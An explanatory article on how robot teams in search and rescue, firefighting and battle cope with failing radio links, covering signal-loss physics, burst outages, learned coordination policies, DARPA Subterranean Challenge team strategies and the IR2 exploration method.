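# Robot teams in search and rescue, firefighting and battle: unreliable radio links and the safety of learned coordination

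## Robot teams, radio links and learned policies

A robot team is a group of drones, ground robots or both that divide one job among themselves and exchange messages by radio while they do it. People build such teams because a single robot has only one battery, one set of sensors and one payload. A team covers more ground, sees the same object from several sides and keeps working when a member breaks down, as *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) explains, but its members have to coordinate. Each robot follows a coordination policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it senses and the messages its teammates send. Those messages arrive by radio, and the team's safety depends on what it does when they are missing, late or false.

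Engineers can write the policy by hand, or they can store it in a neural network and let training set the network's weights, which makes it a learned policy. An engineer can read a handwritten rule and see what it does when a link fails and no message arrives. It is hard to tell this from a network's weights, so in practice engineers have to run the network to find out.

### Search and rescue, firefighting and battle

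In *Learning Practical Communication Strategies in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) group search and rescue, firefighting and battlefield defence as jobs in which the radio links change as the robots move, though the three differ in most other respects.

Search-and-rescue robots enter a collapsed building, mine or tunnel, map it and report where the survivors are. A human crew then acts on the map. The people at risk are those still trapped and the rescuers, who may walk into a passage that no robot checked. The mission lasts minutes or hours, and a report that arrives ten minutes late is often still useful. The site is usually enough to break the radio link, even without deliberate interference. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) lists interwoven hallways, underground tunnels, shielded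 rooms and thick steel-reinforced walls among the reasons a stable connection is hard or impossible to maintain.

In firefighting, drones look for new ignitions, track the edge of the fire and in some designs drop water or retardant on it. Failure endangers residents, ground crews and the pilots of crewed aircraft in the same airspace. There is less time than in a mine, because a fire that one drone load could put out may be too large for that minutes later, and a map of a wind-driven front goes out of date while it waits to be sent. Distance, ridgelines and other radio traffic at the fire can disrupt the links, but there is normally no opponent here either.

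Battlefield drones scout, relay messages and attack. If the drone team fails, soldiers who rely on it may die. Civilians or friendly troops may also die if a drone strikes the wrong target because a correction never reached it. Decisions sometimes have to be made in seconds. The opponent also jams the link on purpose, may capture a drone and use its radio, and can choose where to do so. The link is therefore likely to fail near the target, where the team needs it most. A similar problem occurs underground without an opponent, because the unexplored part of a mine has no relays yet.

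The three settings overlap. In a hardware demonstration, *CoCoPlan* (2026) had two drones and four ground robots look for fire hazards and rescue victims in a single mission. In all three settings, avoiding collisions requires faster reactions than the mission itself does. Two drones flying toward each other at 10 metres per second each have half a second left when they are 10 metres apart, so a radio link can be good enough for the search but much too slow to prevent a collision.

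### How radio links fail

Radio signals weaken with distance even when nothing is in the way. Engineers count the loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which each 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. For free space, the formula in ITU's *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024), from the UN agency for telecommunications, is

$$L = 32.4 + 20\log_{10} f + 20\log_{10} d$$

with the frequency $f$ in megahertz and the distance $d$ in kilometres. Doubling $d$ adds $20\log_{10} 2$, or about 6 dB, which leaves a quarter of the power. At 5.8 gigahertz, the band that *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) gives for the winning robots in an underground contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the loss comes to about 88 dB at 100 metres and 94 dB at 200.

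Radio signals fade much faster with distance in tunnels than in free space. In *ACHORD*, Saboia, Clark and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula of the same form to experimental data for their own underground robots. They got a multiplier of 38.3 in front of the logarithm of distance, compared with 20 in free space. At that rate, each doubling of distance weakens the signal by 11.5 dB, leaving one fourteenth of the power. If the loss at one metre is the same in both cases, the signal at 100 metres is nearly 37 dB weaker in the tunnel than in free space, a factor of about 4,600.

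A weaker signal also carries less data. A channel can carry at most $W\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$ bits per second, where $W$ is the width of the channel in hertz and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. Saboia's group counts a link as strong at 20 dB or more. At their fitted rate of signal loss, doubling the length of a 20 dB link lowers the limit from 6.7 bits per second per hertz to 3.0.

These smooth curves are averages, and signals do not follow them around corners. Biggie and McGuire (2022), in *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments*, found that their radio signals could not get through rock or concrete, so they had to rely on line of sight and unreliable reflections around corners. The operators of the mine robot in *Rhino* (2023) lost contact with it as soon as it drove out of sight of the base station's directional antenna. *CERBERUS* (2022) gives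 a range of about 100 metres for relay radios on the floor of a straight tunnel, but reports that two nearby radios sometimes had a worse link than two further apart. That team had a human decide where to drop each relay.

Relays are the usual way to extend radio range. In a mesh network, robots and dropped relay nodes pass on each other's messages, replacing one long, weak hop with several shorter, stronger ones. *Wi-Fi HaLow (IEEE 802.11ah) for Long-Range Monitoring Links* (2026) reports outdoor measurements in which a single hop of 814 metres carried 0.15 megabits per second, while a connection to a point 840 metres away through two relays carried 1.18.

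But the relays have to share the radio channel. Li, Blake and colleagues, in *Capacity of Ad Hoc Wireless Networks*, attribute the surprisingly low capacity of such networks to every node having to forward other nodes' packets as well as its own. In *DiscoverFriends* (2015), four tablets chained on one channel reached at best about 19 megabits per second over one hop, 18 over two and 10 over three. Part of the last drop was due to how the tablets were positioned. In one layout of the simulated drone network in *Design of Ad Hoc Wireless Mesh Networks Formed by Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), some drones could deliver no data at all when the network size was seven or more.

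Interference and jamming disrupt radio links at the receiver. In the simulated radio of Hu, Zhang and colleagues, a robot decodes a packet only if the signal exceeds noise and interference combined by a set margin, 15 dB in one of their games. If the signal falls short of the margin but is still strong enough to detect, the robot registers that a packet arrived but cannot read it. If the signal is weaker still, the robot cannot tell that anything was sent. A jammer can therefore make a packet unreadable or undetectable without affecting the sender. Suppose a jammer transmits with the same power as a teammate from half the distance in open air. The jammer's signal arrives 6 dB stronger than the teammate's, which is then 21 dB short of the 15 dB margin.

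### What the receiver gets

The causes are many, but they reach a robot's software in a few forms, and a policy has to cope with the forms.

A lost message never arrives, and the packet loss rate is the share of messages lost. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, explain that damaged messages tend to be lost because each packet carries an error-detecting code and the receiver discards any packet that fails the check. A delayed message arrives with old content. Latency is the time between sending and arrival. For two cooperating mining robots in *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025), it reached 500 milliseconds, and that is all the time the two drones above had.

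Low bandwidth, where the link works but carries too little data per second, tends to cause delay. Before their final run, Biggie and McGuire had each robot send its full map to the operator. They estimate that sending one such map per second would have needed 5.4 gigabytes over a one-hour run, or 12 megabits per second, when their mesh software could move about 10. The maps filled the channel, and small, urgent reports of found objects waited behind them.

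A network partition splits the team into groups that cannot reach each other. The radio may still work perfectly within each group, so the groups can go on planning separately, send two robots to one room and none to the next, and build maps that disagree. Biggie and McGuire's first mesh software took about 10 seconds on average to restore a connection, and its replacement took about 1, which matters when two robots are in line of sight for only a moment. A robot that can no longer reach its human operator has a lost link, whether or not its teammates are still in range.

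A false message arrives on time and passes the error check, but its content is wrong because the sender's sensor is faulty or an opponent forged it. More relays and a stronger signal do not protect against it. Hu, Yao and colleagues point out that a lost message only deprives the receiver of information, while a manipulated one misleads the receiver and also distorts how it interprets later messages.

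### The task as a formal model

Research on learned coordination mostly uses one mathematical model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives the standard definition. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$. For a fire, that could be which patches of forest are burning and where each drone is. Each of $N$ agents, here the robots, receives a local observation $o^i_t$, such as its own camera image, and picks an action $a^i_t$. The joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$ determines the probabilities of the next state, and the team as a whole receives one reward $R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)$, perhaps minus the number of burning patches. The aim is a set of policies $\pi$, one per agent, that maximises

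$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This definition has no separate place for messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) adds them. Agent $j$ sends agent $i$ a message $m^{ji}$, and a link variable $\iota^{ji}$ is 1 if the link works and 0 if it does not. Agent $i$ then acts on its observation and on what got through:

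$$a^i \sim \pi^i(\,\cdot \mid o^i, M^i), \qquad M^i=\{\iota^{ji}m^{ji}\}_{j\neq i}$$

Perfect communication is the special case in which every $\iota$ is always 1. The notation is convenient but coarse, since it uses 0 for late, garbled and missing messages alike, though each needs a different response.

An agent sees only part of the world, so a good policy usually has to use the whole history of its observations, and the number of possible policies grows very quickly as missions get longer. By Amato's count, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and a mission of five steps already has $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together by trial and error on the reward, usually in simulation, rather than checking every policy. Training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible histories, and the trained network's behaviour in the rest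 depends on how well it generalises.

Training usually uses centralised training with decentralised execution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant scheme for cooperative teams. Sharma, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, reviewed its variants in *Survey of Recent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Utilizing Centralized Training*. In a common version, the team plays through simulated missions while an extra network, the critic, receives the full state and everyone's actions and estimates the reward still to come, $Q(s,a^1,\dots,a^N)$. The algorithm shifts each agent's policy toward actions with higher estimates. When training ends, the engineers discard the critic and copy each policy onto its robot, where it runs on the robot's own observations and the messages that reach it.

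"Decentralised" means that no central computer picks the actions, but a fully decentralised team can still depend on the radio at every step. Amato lists as an advantage of decentralised methods that they need no communication during execution. This is true of policies that take only local observations, but not of policies that also take messages. In the system of Hu, Yao and colleagues, each agent runs its own network on board, yet teammates influence each other's decisions only through broadcast messages.

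### When a policy trained on perfect messages hears nothing

If the simulator delivers every message during training, the policy network always receives a real message from each teammate. When the radio link drops on an actual robot, the software has to handle the missing input.

The software can fill the gap with zeros, as the formula above does when $\iota$ is 0, but the network processes zeros like any other numbers, and they may lie close to a real message that means "nothing found here". The software can also repeat the last message it received, but if the teammate moves at 5 metres per second, its stated position is 50 metres off after ten seconds. Or it can leave the missing message out, but then the network combines the remaining ones in proportions that never occurred in training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of feeding messages to the policy in a three-agent chase game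 over an unreliable simulated radio. The agents took 24.0 steps on average to catch their prey when zeros filled the empty slots, against 18.7 when the network summed only the messages that had arrived. The two designs differ in other ways too, so the zeros may not account for all of the extra steps, and these agents had at least been trained with message losses.

The error also grows. Many of these networks keep a memory from step to step, so one odd input affects later decisions. Those decisions move the robot to places where the trained team would never have gone, and there its own camera images become unfamiliar too. The drop in performance depends on how much the task relies on teamwork. In video-game battles, one team that had trained on perfect messages saw its win rate fall from 57.9% to 6.1% when all messages stopped, while another team's fell only from 93.0% to 70.9%.

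An obvious remedy is to drop messages at random during training, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* describes as one case of its own approach. This exposes the agents to gaps in communication, but the length of those gaps may not match what they encounter in real use.

### How long a silence lasts

The simplest model of loss treats each message as a separate coin toss that fails with probability $p$. Once a run of losses has begun, the chance that it lasts exactly $k$ steps is $p^{k-1}(1-p)$, and its average length is

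$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

steps. At $p = 0.9$, which sounds catastrophic, the average run is 10 steps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second is without news of a given teammate for one second at a time. The chance that a run reaches 30 steps is $0.9^{29}$, so about 5% of runs last three seconds or more.

When a robot turns a corner in a mine, it loses every message until it drives back or somebody drops a relay. This is called burst loss. Saboia and colleagues recorded the longest time that any robot went without passing data to the base in each of four underground runs. The times were 813, 49, 1,058 and 98 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the longest outage, nearly 18 minutes, spans more than 10,000 decisions. The shortest would be 490 losses in a row, which has a probability of about 4 in $10^{23}$ under the coin-toss model at 90% loss. An agent trained on independent losses, however severe,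 will therefore almost never encounter the kind of outage that a corner causes.

The packet loss rate is therefore a poor summary by itself. A robot that loses contact for six consecutive minutes in an hour and receives everything otherwise has a loss rate of 10%, much lower than 90%, but it has to get through a gap of 3,600 steps. Tests with bursts of losses can also be milder than they sound. The bursty channel that Hu, Yao and colleagues tested lengthens the average gap by a factor of 1.43, for example from one second to 1.4 seconds.

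### Three questions about failure

When a radio link fails, it helps to ask separately whether the team still performs, whether it stays within its safety limits, and whether it detects the loss of contact. Detecting the loss here means only that software on the robot holds a value that changes when contact ends.

Losing radio contact can affect a team's safety and its performance differently. Drones that hover in place when the radio goes quiet are safe for as long as the battery lasts, but they stop searching. A team can also find nearly as many survivors as before while its robots pass within centimetres of each other. A shared reward does not guarantee both safety and performance, because it combines them into a single number, and a policy can accept rare collisions in exchange for a faster search unless the designers penalize collisions heavily enough. That is one reason to add a safety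 filter, a separate component that checks each action the policy chooses and replaces it if it could break a limit. These filters often use mathematical conditions called barrier functions.

Graceful degradation is a measure of performance, meaning that results decline gradually as links get worse rather than collapsing suddenly. Researchers usually show it by plotting the team's score against the packet loss rate. For the reasons just given, they can infer little from such a curve about a ten-minute outage. The mining robots in *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* did well in a small-scale test of an outage. After one robot had sent the other its start signal, the Wi-Fi went off. The second robot finished positioning its legs, waited, and reported completion when the network came back. It was following a fixed sequence of behaviours, none of them learned.

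A fail-safe behaviour is a fixed action, such as stopping, landing or returning, that a robot takes when it detects a fault. In *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), a robot that has been out of range of the base for more than 10 minutes retraces its steps until it regains contact. This rule is also handwritten, and it works only because the robot uses a timer to detect that it is out of range. To detect lost contact, Biggie and McGuire had every robot broadcast a periodic "heartbeat", and their software marked a teammate as offline when its heartbeats stopped arriving.

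Setting such a timer balances false alarms against slow reactions. If a robot is sent ten heartbeats a second over a single link and each has an independent 90% chance of being lost, a three-second timer raises a false alarm about 150 times an hour. A ten-second timer raises one about every ten hours, but a drone at 5 metres per second flies 50 metres before it reacts to a real outage. The safe action also depends on the setting. A ground robot that stops in a narrow tunnel can block the others, a drone that lands ahead of a fire will burn, and one that flies home from a battlefield may show the enemy where its operator is.

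## Underground rescue: the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

From 2018 to 2021 DARPA ran the Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robot teams that could search mines, damaged buildings and caves before rescue crews went in. The Tunnel event took place in a research coal mine in August 2019, and the Urban event took place in February 2020 in a nuclear power plant that never opened. DARPA cancelled the physical Cave event because of the pandemic. For the final, in September 2021, it built a course with tunnel, urban and cave sections inside a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky, and eight teams sent robots into it.

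Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including heated mannequins posing as survivors, backpacks, mobile phones and pockets of gas. Teams earned a point for each report that identified the right kind of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. DARPA also capped the number of reports, at 45 according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* and at 40 according to Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*. Once the robots had entered the course, only each team's human supervisor could communicate with them. The supervisor worked at a base station outside the entrance, and every report went to DARPA through that station. A robot that found a survivor but never regained contact earned nothing, so the score partly measured communication.

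DARPA (2021) published final scores of 23 points each for CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, 18 for MARBLE, 17 for Explorer, 13 for CoSTAR, 7 for CTU-CRAS-NORLAB and 2 each for Coordinated Robotics and Robotika. CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, won the tie because its last successful report came earlier, with more than a minute left on the clock. CSIRO Data61, from Australia's national science agency, made its last successful report with 25 seconds left. First place paid a million dollars more than second. MARBLE, from the University of Colorado, came third. The scores also reflect luck with hardware. CoSTAR brought eight robots, but according to *An Addendum to NeBula* their locomotion systems failed in the last round, and the team could not deploy them as planned.

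### Extending the link

The course had one entrance, a sloping tunnel with a sharp turn. The tunnel led to an opening with a passage into each of the three sections. Rock or concrete therefore blocked the line of sight between the base station and most of the course.

The robots' own equipment caused some of the network problems. CSIRO Data61's ground robots searched for mobile phones by sending Bluetooth queries. After the Urban event, Kottege, Williams and colleagues found that these queries were badly degrading the team's mesh network, which used the same 2.4 gigahertz band (*Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*, 2023). They stopped using Bluetooth and looked for the phones' Wi-Fi signals instead. Several times, a newly installed device also flooded the mesh with packets that should have stayed on the robot, until the engineers restricted the mesh to a list of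 approved computers.

Teams extended their networks with relay nodes, the robots themselves and cable. MARBLE's two wheeled robots carried six relays each, and software picked the drop points from the state of the connection, the distance travelled and whether the robot had turned a corner. CSIRO Data61 had also written software for automatic drops, but left it switched off because a misplaced relay could block a narrow tunnel. Its supervisor ordered each drop manually. CERBERUS's supervisor did the same, and dropped three of the eight relays available. The team attributes this partly to the robots' ability to manage without a link and partly to the supervisor being too busy to think about relays. It believes more relays would have brought reports in sooner, but only if the robots had chosen the drop points themselves.

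Robots can also serve as relays, and Coordinated Robotics built its whole strategy for the Urban event on this. The operator drove a robot by video until the link could no longer carry the picture, then backed it up to where the signal was good and left it there. The next robot drove past it and went further in. This method needs very little autonomy, but each extension of the network takes one robot away from the search, and only one robot moves at a time. Robots can also carry data physically, which engineers call data muling. A robot copies data from a teammate it meets and hands it over when it next reaches the network. This works even if there is never an unbroken chain of radios back to the base.

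CERBERUS also used a cable. Its supervisor drove a wheeled rover to the junction of the three sections, unwinding 300 metres of optical fibre behind it, and parked the rover there as a radio hub. The fibre carried the signal to the junction without any radio hops, and the walls did not affect it. Beyond the junction, the robots still depended on radio.

### From waypoints to autonomy

None of this covered the whole course, so the robots also had to work without a link. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes early courses that included tunnels several kilometres long and buildings with stairs and shafts between levels. Not all the teams had started by assuming that their robots would lose contact. At the Tunnel event, CSIRO Data61's supervisor steered the robots mostly by placing waypoints, which required a working connection. By the Urban event six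 months later, the team's robots explored entirely on their own, and the supervisor had no way to direct them.

That turned out to be too much autonomy, so for the final the team gave the supervisor back some control. The supervisor could raise or lower the priority of an area, including everything beyond a given junction, before anyone knew what was there. The robot stored this preference and applied it later, whether or not it was still in contact. CERBERUS moved in the same direction, from an operator who told each robot where to go and how to get there to a supervisor who assigned areas.

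MARBLE also changed its software after the Tunnel event, where its robots did not coordinate and explored many of the same places. For the Urban event, the robots shared their goals and planned paths, and the team switched to mesh software that reconnected faster. The result was still disappointing, which Biggie and colleagues blame on spreading their effort over too many long-term projects.

### One robot's hour

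Bluey, one of CSIRO Data61's two four-legged Spot robots, illustrates the purpose of this kind of autonomy. In each of two 30-minute practice runs before the final, the team sent a Spot into the urban section, where it lost contact and fell on railway tracks within about ten minutes. After the first fall, another robot came into range and recovered the map, from which the supervisor learned what had happened. After the second, the team recovered nothing before time ran out.

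In the final, the supervisor lowered the priority of the area leading to the tracks while Bluey was still connected. Bluey then lost contact as it approached a subway platform at the far end of the urban section, but it kept exploring. It climbed the stairs to the platform, searched the top, went down to the subway tunnel and came out towards the tunnel section, where a tracked robot called Rat had dropped a relay at a junction. On the way it came briefly into range of Bingo, the other Spot, and copied part of its data.

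About 30 minutes into the run, Bluey regained contact and delivered the data it had collected. Bingo's data showed that it had reached a large cavern at the end of the cave section and had apparently fallen. The supervisor sent Bluey there to continue the search, but at about 40 minutes Bluey fell too and lost contact again. Rat had already lost one of its tracks and blocked a tunnel.

That left Bear, the other tracked robot, which could not get through the low cave passage with a drone on its back. The supervisor launched the drone only to remove it, then drove Bear towards the cavern by remote control, dropping relays along the way to maintain the link. In the last minutes Bear came into range of Bluey. The final successful report reached the base with 25 seconds left and brought the team level with CERBERUS. A robot had detected one more object, but that detection did not reach the base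 in time, and map data was still arriving over a slow link after the hour ended.

Without data muling, the team would have scored at most 22 points. Its last point also depended on a person who saw that the remaining robot was more useful carrying data than searching, and then drove it there.

### When to turn back

A robot out of radio range needs a rule for when to stop exploring and report the objects it has found. MARBLE's robots returned when they had three unreported objects, or when they had explored for five minutes with at least one. The software counted an object as unreported until the base had also received its picture, so a robot stayed in range until the picture arrived.

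CERBERUS used time budgets for exploring out of radio range. A robot without a budget turned back along its own path when it lost contact with the base station. A robot with one could keep exploring for a set time, between 5 and 13 minutes in the final, before it had to return. The return could take as long as the trip out, so with the longest budget the base station could go up to 26 minutes without hearing from the robot. CSIRO Data61 treated the return as a task that robots could trade. If a teammate already held a copy of all the data and could get back sooner, that teammate could return instead while the first robot kept searching.

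Some evidence suggests that robots explore more when they are allowed to leave the network. On its first practice day, CERBERUS let one robot explore out of range. On the second day, it kept all its robots in contact to make sure they would be available for the final. They explored less new ground, which *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* attributes to the restriction. The scores alone are weak evidence, because they fell only from 7 to 6 and DARPA had rearranged the course overnight.

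Return rules can also strand a robot. In the final, a moving obstacle closed a passage in front of ANYmal 1, one of CERBERUS's four-legged robots. After it had made no progress for a while, a watchdog program commanded it to retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked that route too. Only the supervisor could cancel the command, and the robot had no connection there. It stayed in place for the rest of the run, still in working order, because the supervisor did not realise that it was only stuck. ANYmal 4 got stuck in the same way but within radio range, so the supervisor could free it with a new command. A fail-safe behaviour for lost contact must be able to end without contact, for example through a time limit after which the robot tries another route.

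When a robot running CSIRO Data61's software repeatedly failed to get through a passage, the software removed the passage from its map of possible routes. If a robot had travelled that passage before, the software kept it but gave it a heavy penalty in route planning, because deleting the way home by mistake could strand a robot and its data. The robot would then take any other known route, or search for one if none existed.

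### What to send first

A robot that comes back into range may have only moments to hand over its data, on a channel it shares with other robots. MARBLE's engineers gave each type of message a priority. Object reports, robot positions and the supervisor's commands went ahead of map data, and live video came last. The software cut large messages into pieces of up to 1,400 bytes and sent the most urgent pieces first. It allowed only three unacknowledged pieces at a time between any two robots. In tests, raising the limit had at first sped up transfers and then slowed them, as packets began to interfere with each other.

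The robots sent small messages differently, without waiting for a reply. Once a second, each robot broadcast its position and goal, a complete list of the objects it had found so far, and its latest information about its neighbours. If nine broadcasts in a row failed to arrive, the tenth still contained every find. Repeating the list used some bandwidth, but a short list of objects is tiny compared with a map.

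The robots sent only the new parts of their maps to reduce the amount of data they transmitted. In the final, the base station received 125.2 megabytes in total, about one forty-third of what the team estimated it would have received if the robots had sent full maps every second.

CERBERUS let every robot send its status, object reports and map at all times, but only the robot that the supervisor had selected could send camera images. CSIRO Data61's software sent robot status and driving video straight to the base and did not try to recover lost data, since an old video frame is useless to a driver. It stored map data and object reports, which stay useful for longer, and passed them from robot to robot.

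These schemes dealt with the radio, but the supervisor's attention was also limited. CERBERUS had set its gas alarm to half the concentration that DARPA specified, to detect leaks from further away. Between minutes 10 and 15, one robot sent 30 gas reports. They joined a first-come, first-served queue at the base, where even a report with top priority on the network could wait behind false alarms. The supervisor had to work through the queue while directing the other robots, and scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. CSIRO Data61's supervisor received 203 object reports in the hour, of which 174 were false.

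### MARBLE's network in the final

MARBLE published the most detailed measurements. Its two Spots went in first to explore, and the two wheeled robots followed to build the network. According to Biggie and McGuire, the robots were in contact with the base over most of the ground they covered. In an hour, 125.2 megabytes arrived, an average of 0.28 megabits per second, which is less than 3% of what the mesh could carry. This figure excludes traffic between robots and smooths out the bursts when a robot returns with a backlog. Still, the team concluded that it had been too cautious and had left bandwidth unused.

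To check timing, MARBLE measured the gaps between arrivals at the base for a message that one of the Spots sent every second. The gaps clustered around one second, with a standard deviation of 0.04 seconds, across several relays and hundreds of metres. Messages therefore arrived steadily while the robot was connected, but the gaps don't show how old they were, since a constant delay of five seconds would produce the same result. The gaps also reveal little about outages, because ten minutes of silence would add just one long gap to the data. MARBLE did not report a packet loss rate.

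The team used the spare capacity for live video, which it had added shortly before the final. The robots sent one heavily compressed picture a second at the lowest priority, and these pictures made up 51.6 of the 125.2 megabytes. The supervisor spotted five objects in them that the robots' own detectors had missed, which earned five of the team's 18 points. The supervisor also used the video to drive a Spot through fog for ten minutes, and the team then scored six points in the area beyond the fog.

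The network also had failures. Robots passed three objects that their detectors missed in places with no connection, so the supervisor could not see them either. An attempt to drive a Spot down a flight of stairs by remote control failed after more than three minutes because the link kept dropping out. The priorities applied only within each robot, so one robot's video could delay another's object reports. The rest of the software had no information about the state of the network, so it could not improve the picture quality when there was spare bandwidth.

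MARBLE's robots mostly stayed connected and mapped nearly half the course, while CSIRO Data61's spent long periods out of contact and mapped 91%. Terrain, rather than radio, stopped MARBLE's robots, so coverage is a poor way to compare how the two teams handled communication. MARBLE's robots could not get through the narrowest passages, one slipped on wet-looking rock in the cave section and fell, and the Spots could not go down stairs without help.

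### Which parts were learned

Much of what each robot could do on its own came from training. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 both used neural networks to detect objects, trained on about 40,000 labelled images and more than 30,000 respectively. CERBERUS's four-legged robots also used a learned walking controller which, according to Kottege and colleagues, combined several kinds of sensor data to cross rough ground and stairs.

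In CERBERUS, the supervisor did most of the coordination by assigning each robot a section of the course. The robots did not use each other's data, and two of them could report the same object. MARBLE's robots followed handwritten rules. If two had chosen conflicting goals, the software requested a different goal from the planner, and when two met in a passage, the one with lower priority waited. The rules for returning and for dropping relays fed into the same decision program, which added up weights for the mission's objectives and picked the behaviour with the highest total.

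CSIRO Data61 had the most elaborate method, an auction. Each robot keeps a short list of tasks, such as exploring the end of a particular tunnel, and the team tries to maximise

$$S=\sum_a\sum_i \lambda^{\tau_{a,i}}\,c_{a,i}$$

where $c_{a,i}$ is the reward for the $i$-th task on robot $a$'s list, $\tau_{a,i}$ is the time at which the robot expects to finish it, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later completion worth less. Each robot bids for the task that would add most to the value of its list. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 per minute and a task has a reward of 1. A robot that could finish it in two minutes would bid 0.81, one that needs six minutes would bid 0.53, and the nearer robot would get the job.

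The auction needs no central computer, so two robots deep in the course can keep dividing work between themselves after losing contact with the base. But robots that cannot reach each other do not receive each other's bids, and both may take the same task. The engineers made this less likely by penalising robots for sharing a route back to the base, which spreads them over different branches. They also gave all exploration tasks the same reward. An earlier version based rewards on an estimate of how much new space a robot would see, and it kept sending robots to large rooms instead of narrow openings, which often mattered more.

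CSIRO Data61 tried a learned policy for one task, driving a 78-centimetre-wide robot through an 80-centimetre door. The policy succeeded in 93% of attempts in simulation and 73% on the real robot. The team chose a handwritten planner instead because it did not expect the policy to cope with passages unlike those in its training. Many tunnels in the final were narrower than the team had prepared for, and its tracked robots used the handwritten planner for about a fifth of their time. The learned policy never ran on that course, so the team's doubts about it were not tested there, though its lower success rate on the real robot makes them reasonable.

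None of these three teams used a learned policy to coordinate its robots, so their results cannot show whether one would have done better or worse. They also do not show that sophisticated coordination wins, since CERBERUS, where a person assigned the areas, scored the same as CSIRO Data61, which used an auction. A learned policy would have to handle the conditions these teams met, including half an hour without contact, teammates that have fallen over out of sight and a return route that has closed.

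Training for those conditions would have been difficult with the tools the teams had. Kottege and colleagues report that their simulator modelled communications poorly and that they ran into extensive problems when they finally put the whole fleet on one network. They also lacked regular access to an underground site with realistic radio conditions, which is one reason they never trusted their automatic relay drops.

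## Learned search by robots that lose contact

At the Subterranean Challenge, handwritten rules sent a robot back into radio range after a set time or a set number of finds. Such rules take little account of how long the drive is or how much a teammate would gain from the robot's information. Several groups have since trained policies to weigh the drive against the gain, mostly for robots that map an area together and can merge their maps only when the robots are close together.

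### When a detour pays

Suppose two robots search the corridors of a building at 0.5 metres per second. They last exchanged maps $T$ seconds ago, and both have been searching new corridors ever since, so each map lacks $0.5T$ metres that the other robot has covered. If the robots stay apart, each will search some fraction $q$ of that length again. If they meet, each drives a detour of $d$ metres. The meeting shortens both paths when

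$$d < 0.5\,q\,T$$

Suppose $q = 1/3$ and meeting requires each robot to make a detour of 80 metres, 40 out and 40 back. After 10 minutes each robot has covered 300 metres, so meeting saves it 100 metres of repeated search, which is more than the detour. After 5 minutes meeting would save only 50 metres. The saving equals the detour at 8 minutes.

If the teammate has only a 0.7 probability of turning up, the expected saving after 10 minutes drops to 70 metres, and the 80-metre detour is not worthwhile until about 11 minutes. If 50 of those 80 metres run through unsearched corridors, the detour adds only 30 metres of extra travel and is worthwhile after just 3 minutes when the teammate is certain to turn up.

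In practice, neither robot knows $q$ or where the other one is, so software has to estimate the trade-off. Engineers can write that estimate by hand. *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2026) describes a planner that makes such an estimate at scheduled times. Each robot looks for a route to a known communication point that passes unexplored places on the way, and takes it only if the detour is short. After many missed chances, the robots must meet. In simulation, the planner cut exploration time by up to 23% compared with existing strategies.

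Robots can also sometimes exchange data without meeting. In the simulated caves of *RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration* (2026), some openings let radio signals through but not robots. Exploration was slowest and paths were longest when robots had to meet for every transmission.

### How IR2 learns to meet

Tan, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *IR2*, left the estimate to training. In their system each robot turns its map into a graph of places where it could go next, dense nearby and sparse further away. Every node carries its coordinates and four other values:

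- the number of visible frontier points, which lie on the boundary between known and unknown space
- whether the robot has already been there
- whether the robot itself or a teammate is there, as far as the robot knows
- the "map surplus", which marks a trail towards a teammate that probably lacks part of the robot's map

The trail appears once the robot's map exceeds the map it believes its teammate has by a minimum area, and the values along the trail rise towards the teammate. The policy network takes the whole graph as input and selects one of the nearest nodes in line of sight. The robot drives there, and the network selects again. A robot that follows the trail far enough comes into range of its teammate, without a separate action for meeting or an agreed time or place.

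The reward for each move is

$$r = \alpha_1 r_o + \alpha_2 r_d + \alpha_3 r_f + \alpha_4 r_s + r_c$$

Here $r_o$ counts the frontier points visible from the new place, $r_d$ is a penalty for distance, $r_s$ is the map surplus at the new place and $r_c$ is a bonus for finishing. $r_f$ counts new frontier points on the whole team's combined map, which only the simulator has. The weights $\alpha$ balance the terms. A robot that searches a teammate's corridor again gets no reward from $r_f$, even though it could not have known the teammate had been there, and over many missions this discourages duplicated search. Since $r_s$ directly rewards robots for heading towards a teammate, the designers built in part of the strategy, and the robots had to learn in training when the trail is worth following.

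In the simulator, two robots are either fully connected or not connected at all. One model connects them if they are within a fixed distance, 30 metres in the main tests. The other connects them if enough signal power arrives, given the distance and obstacles between them. Connected robots exchange maps, graphs and positions, through intermediate robots if necessary. Tan and colleagues left latency and packet loss to future work, but training did include long outages, because some maps had corridors that keep robots apart for long periods.

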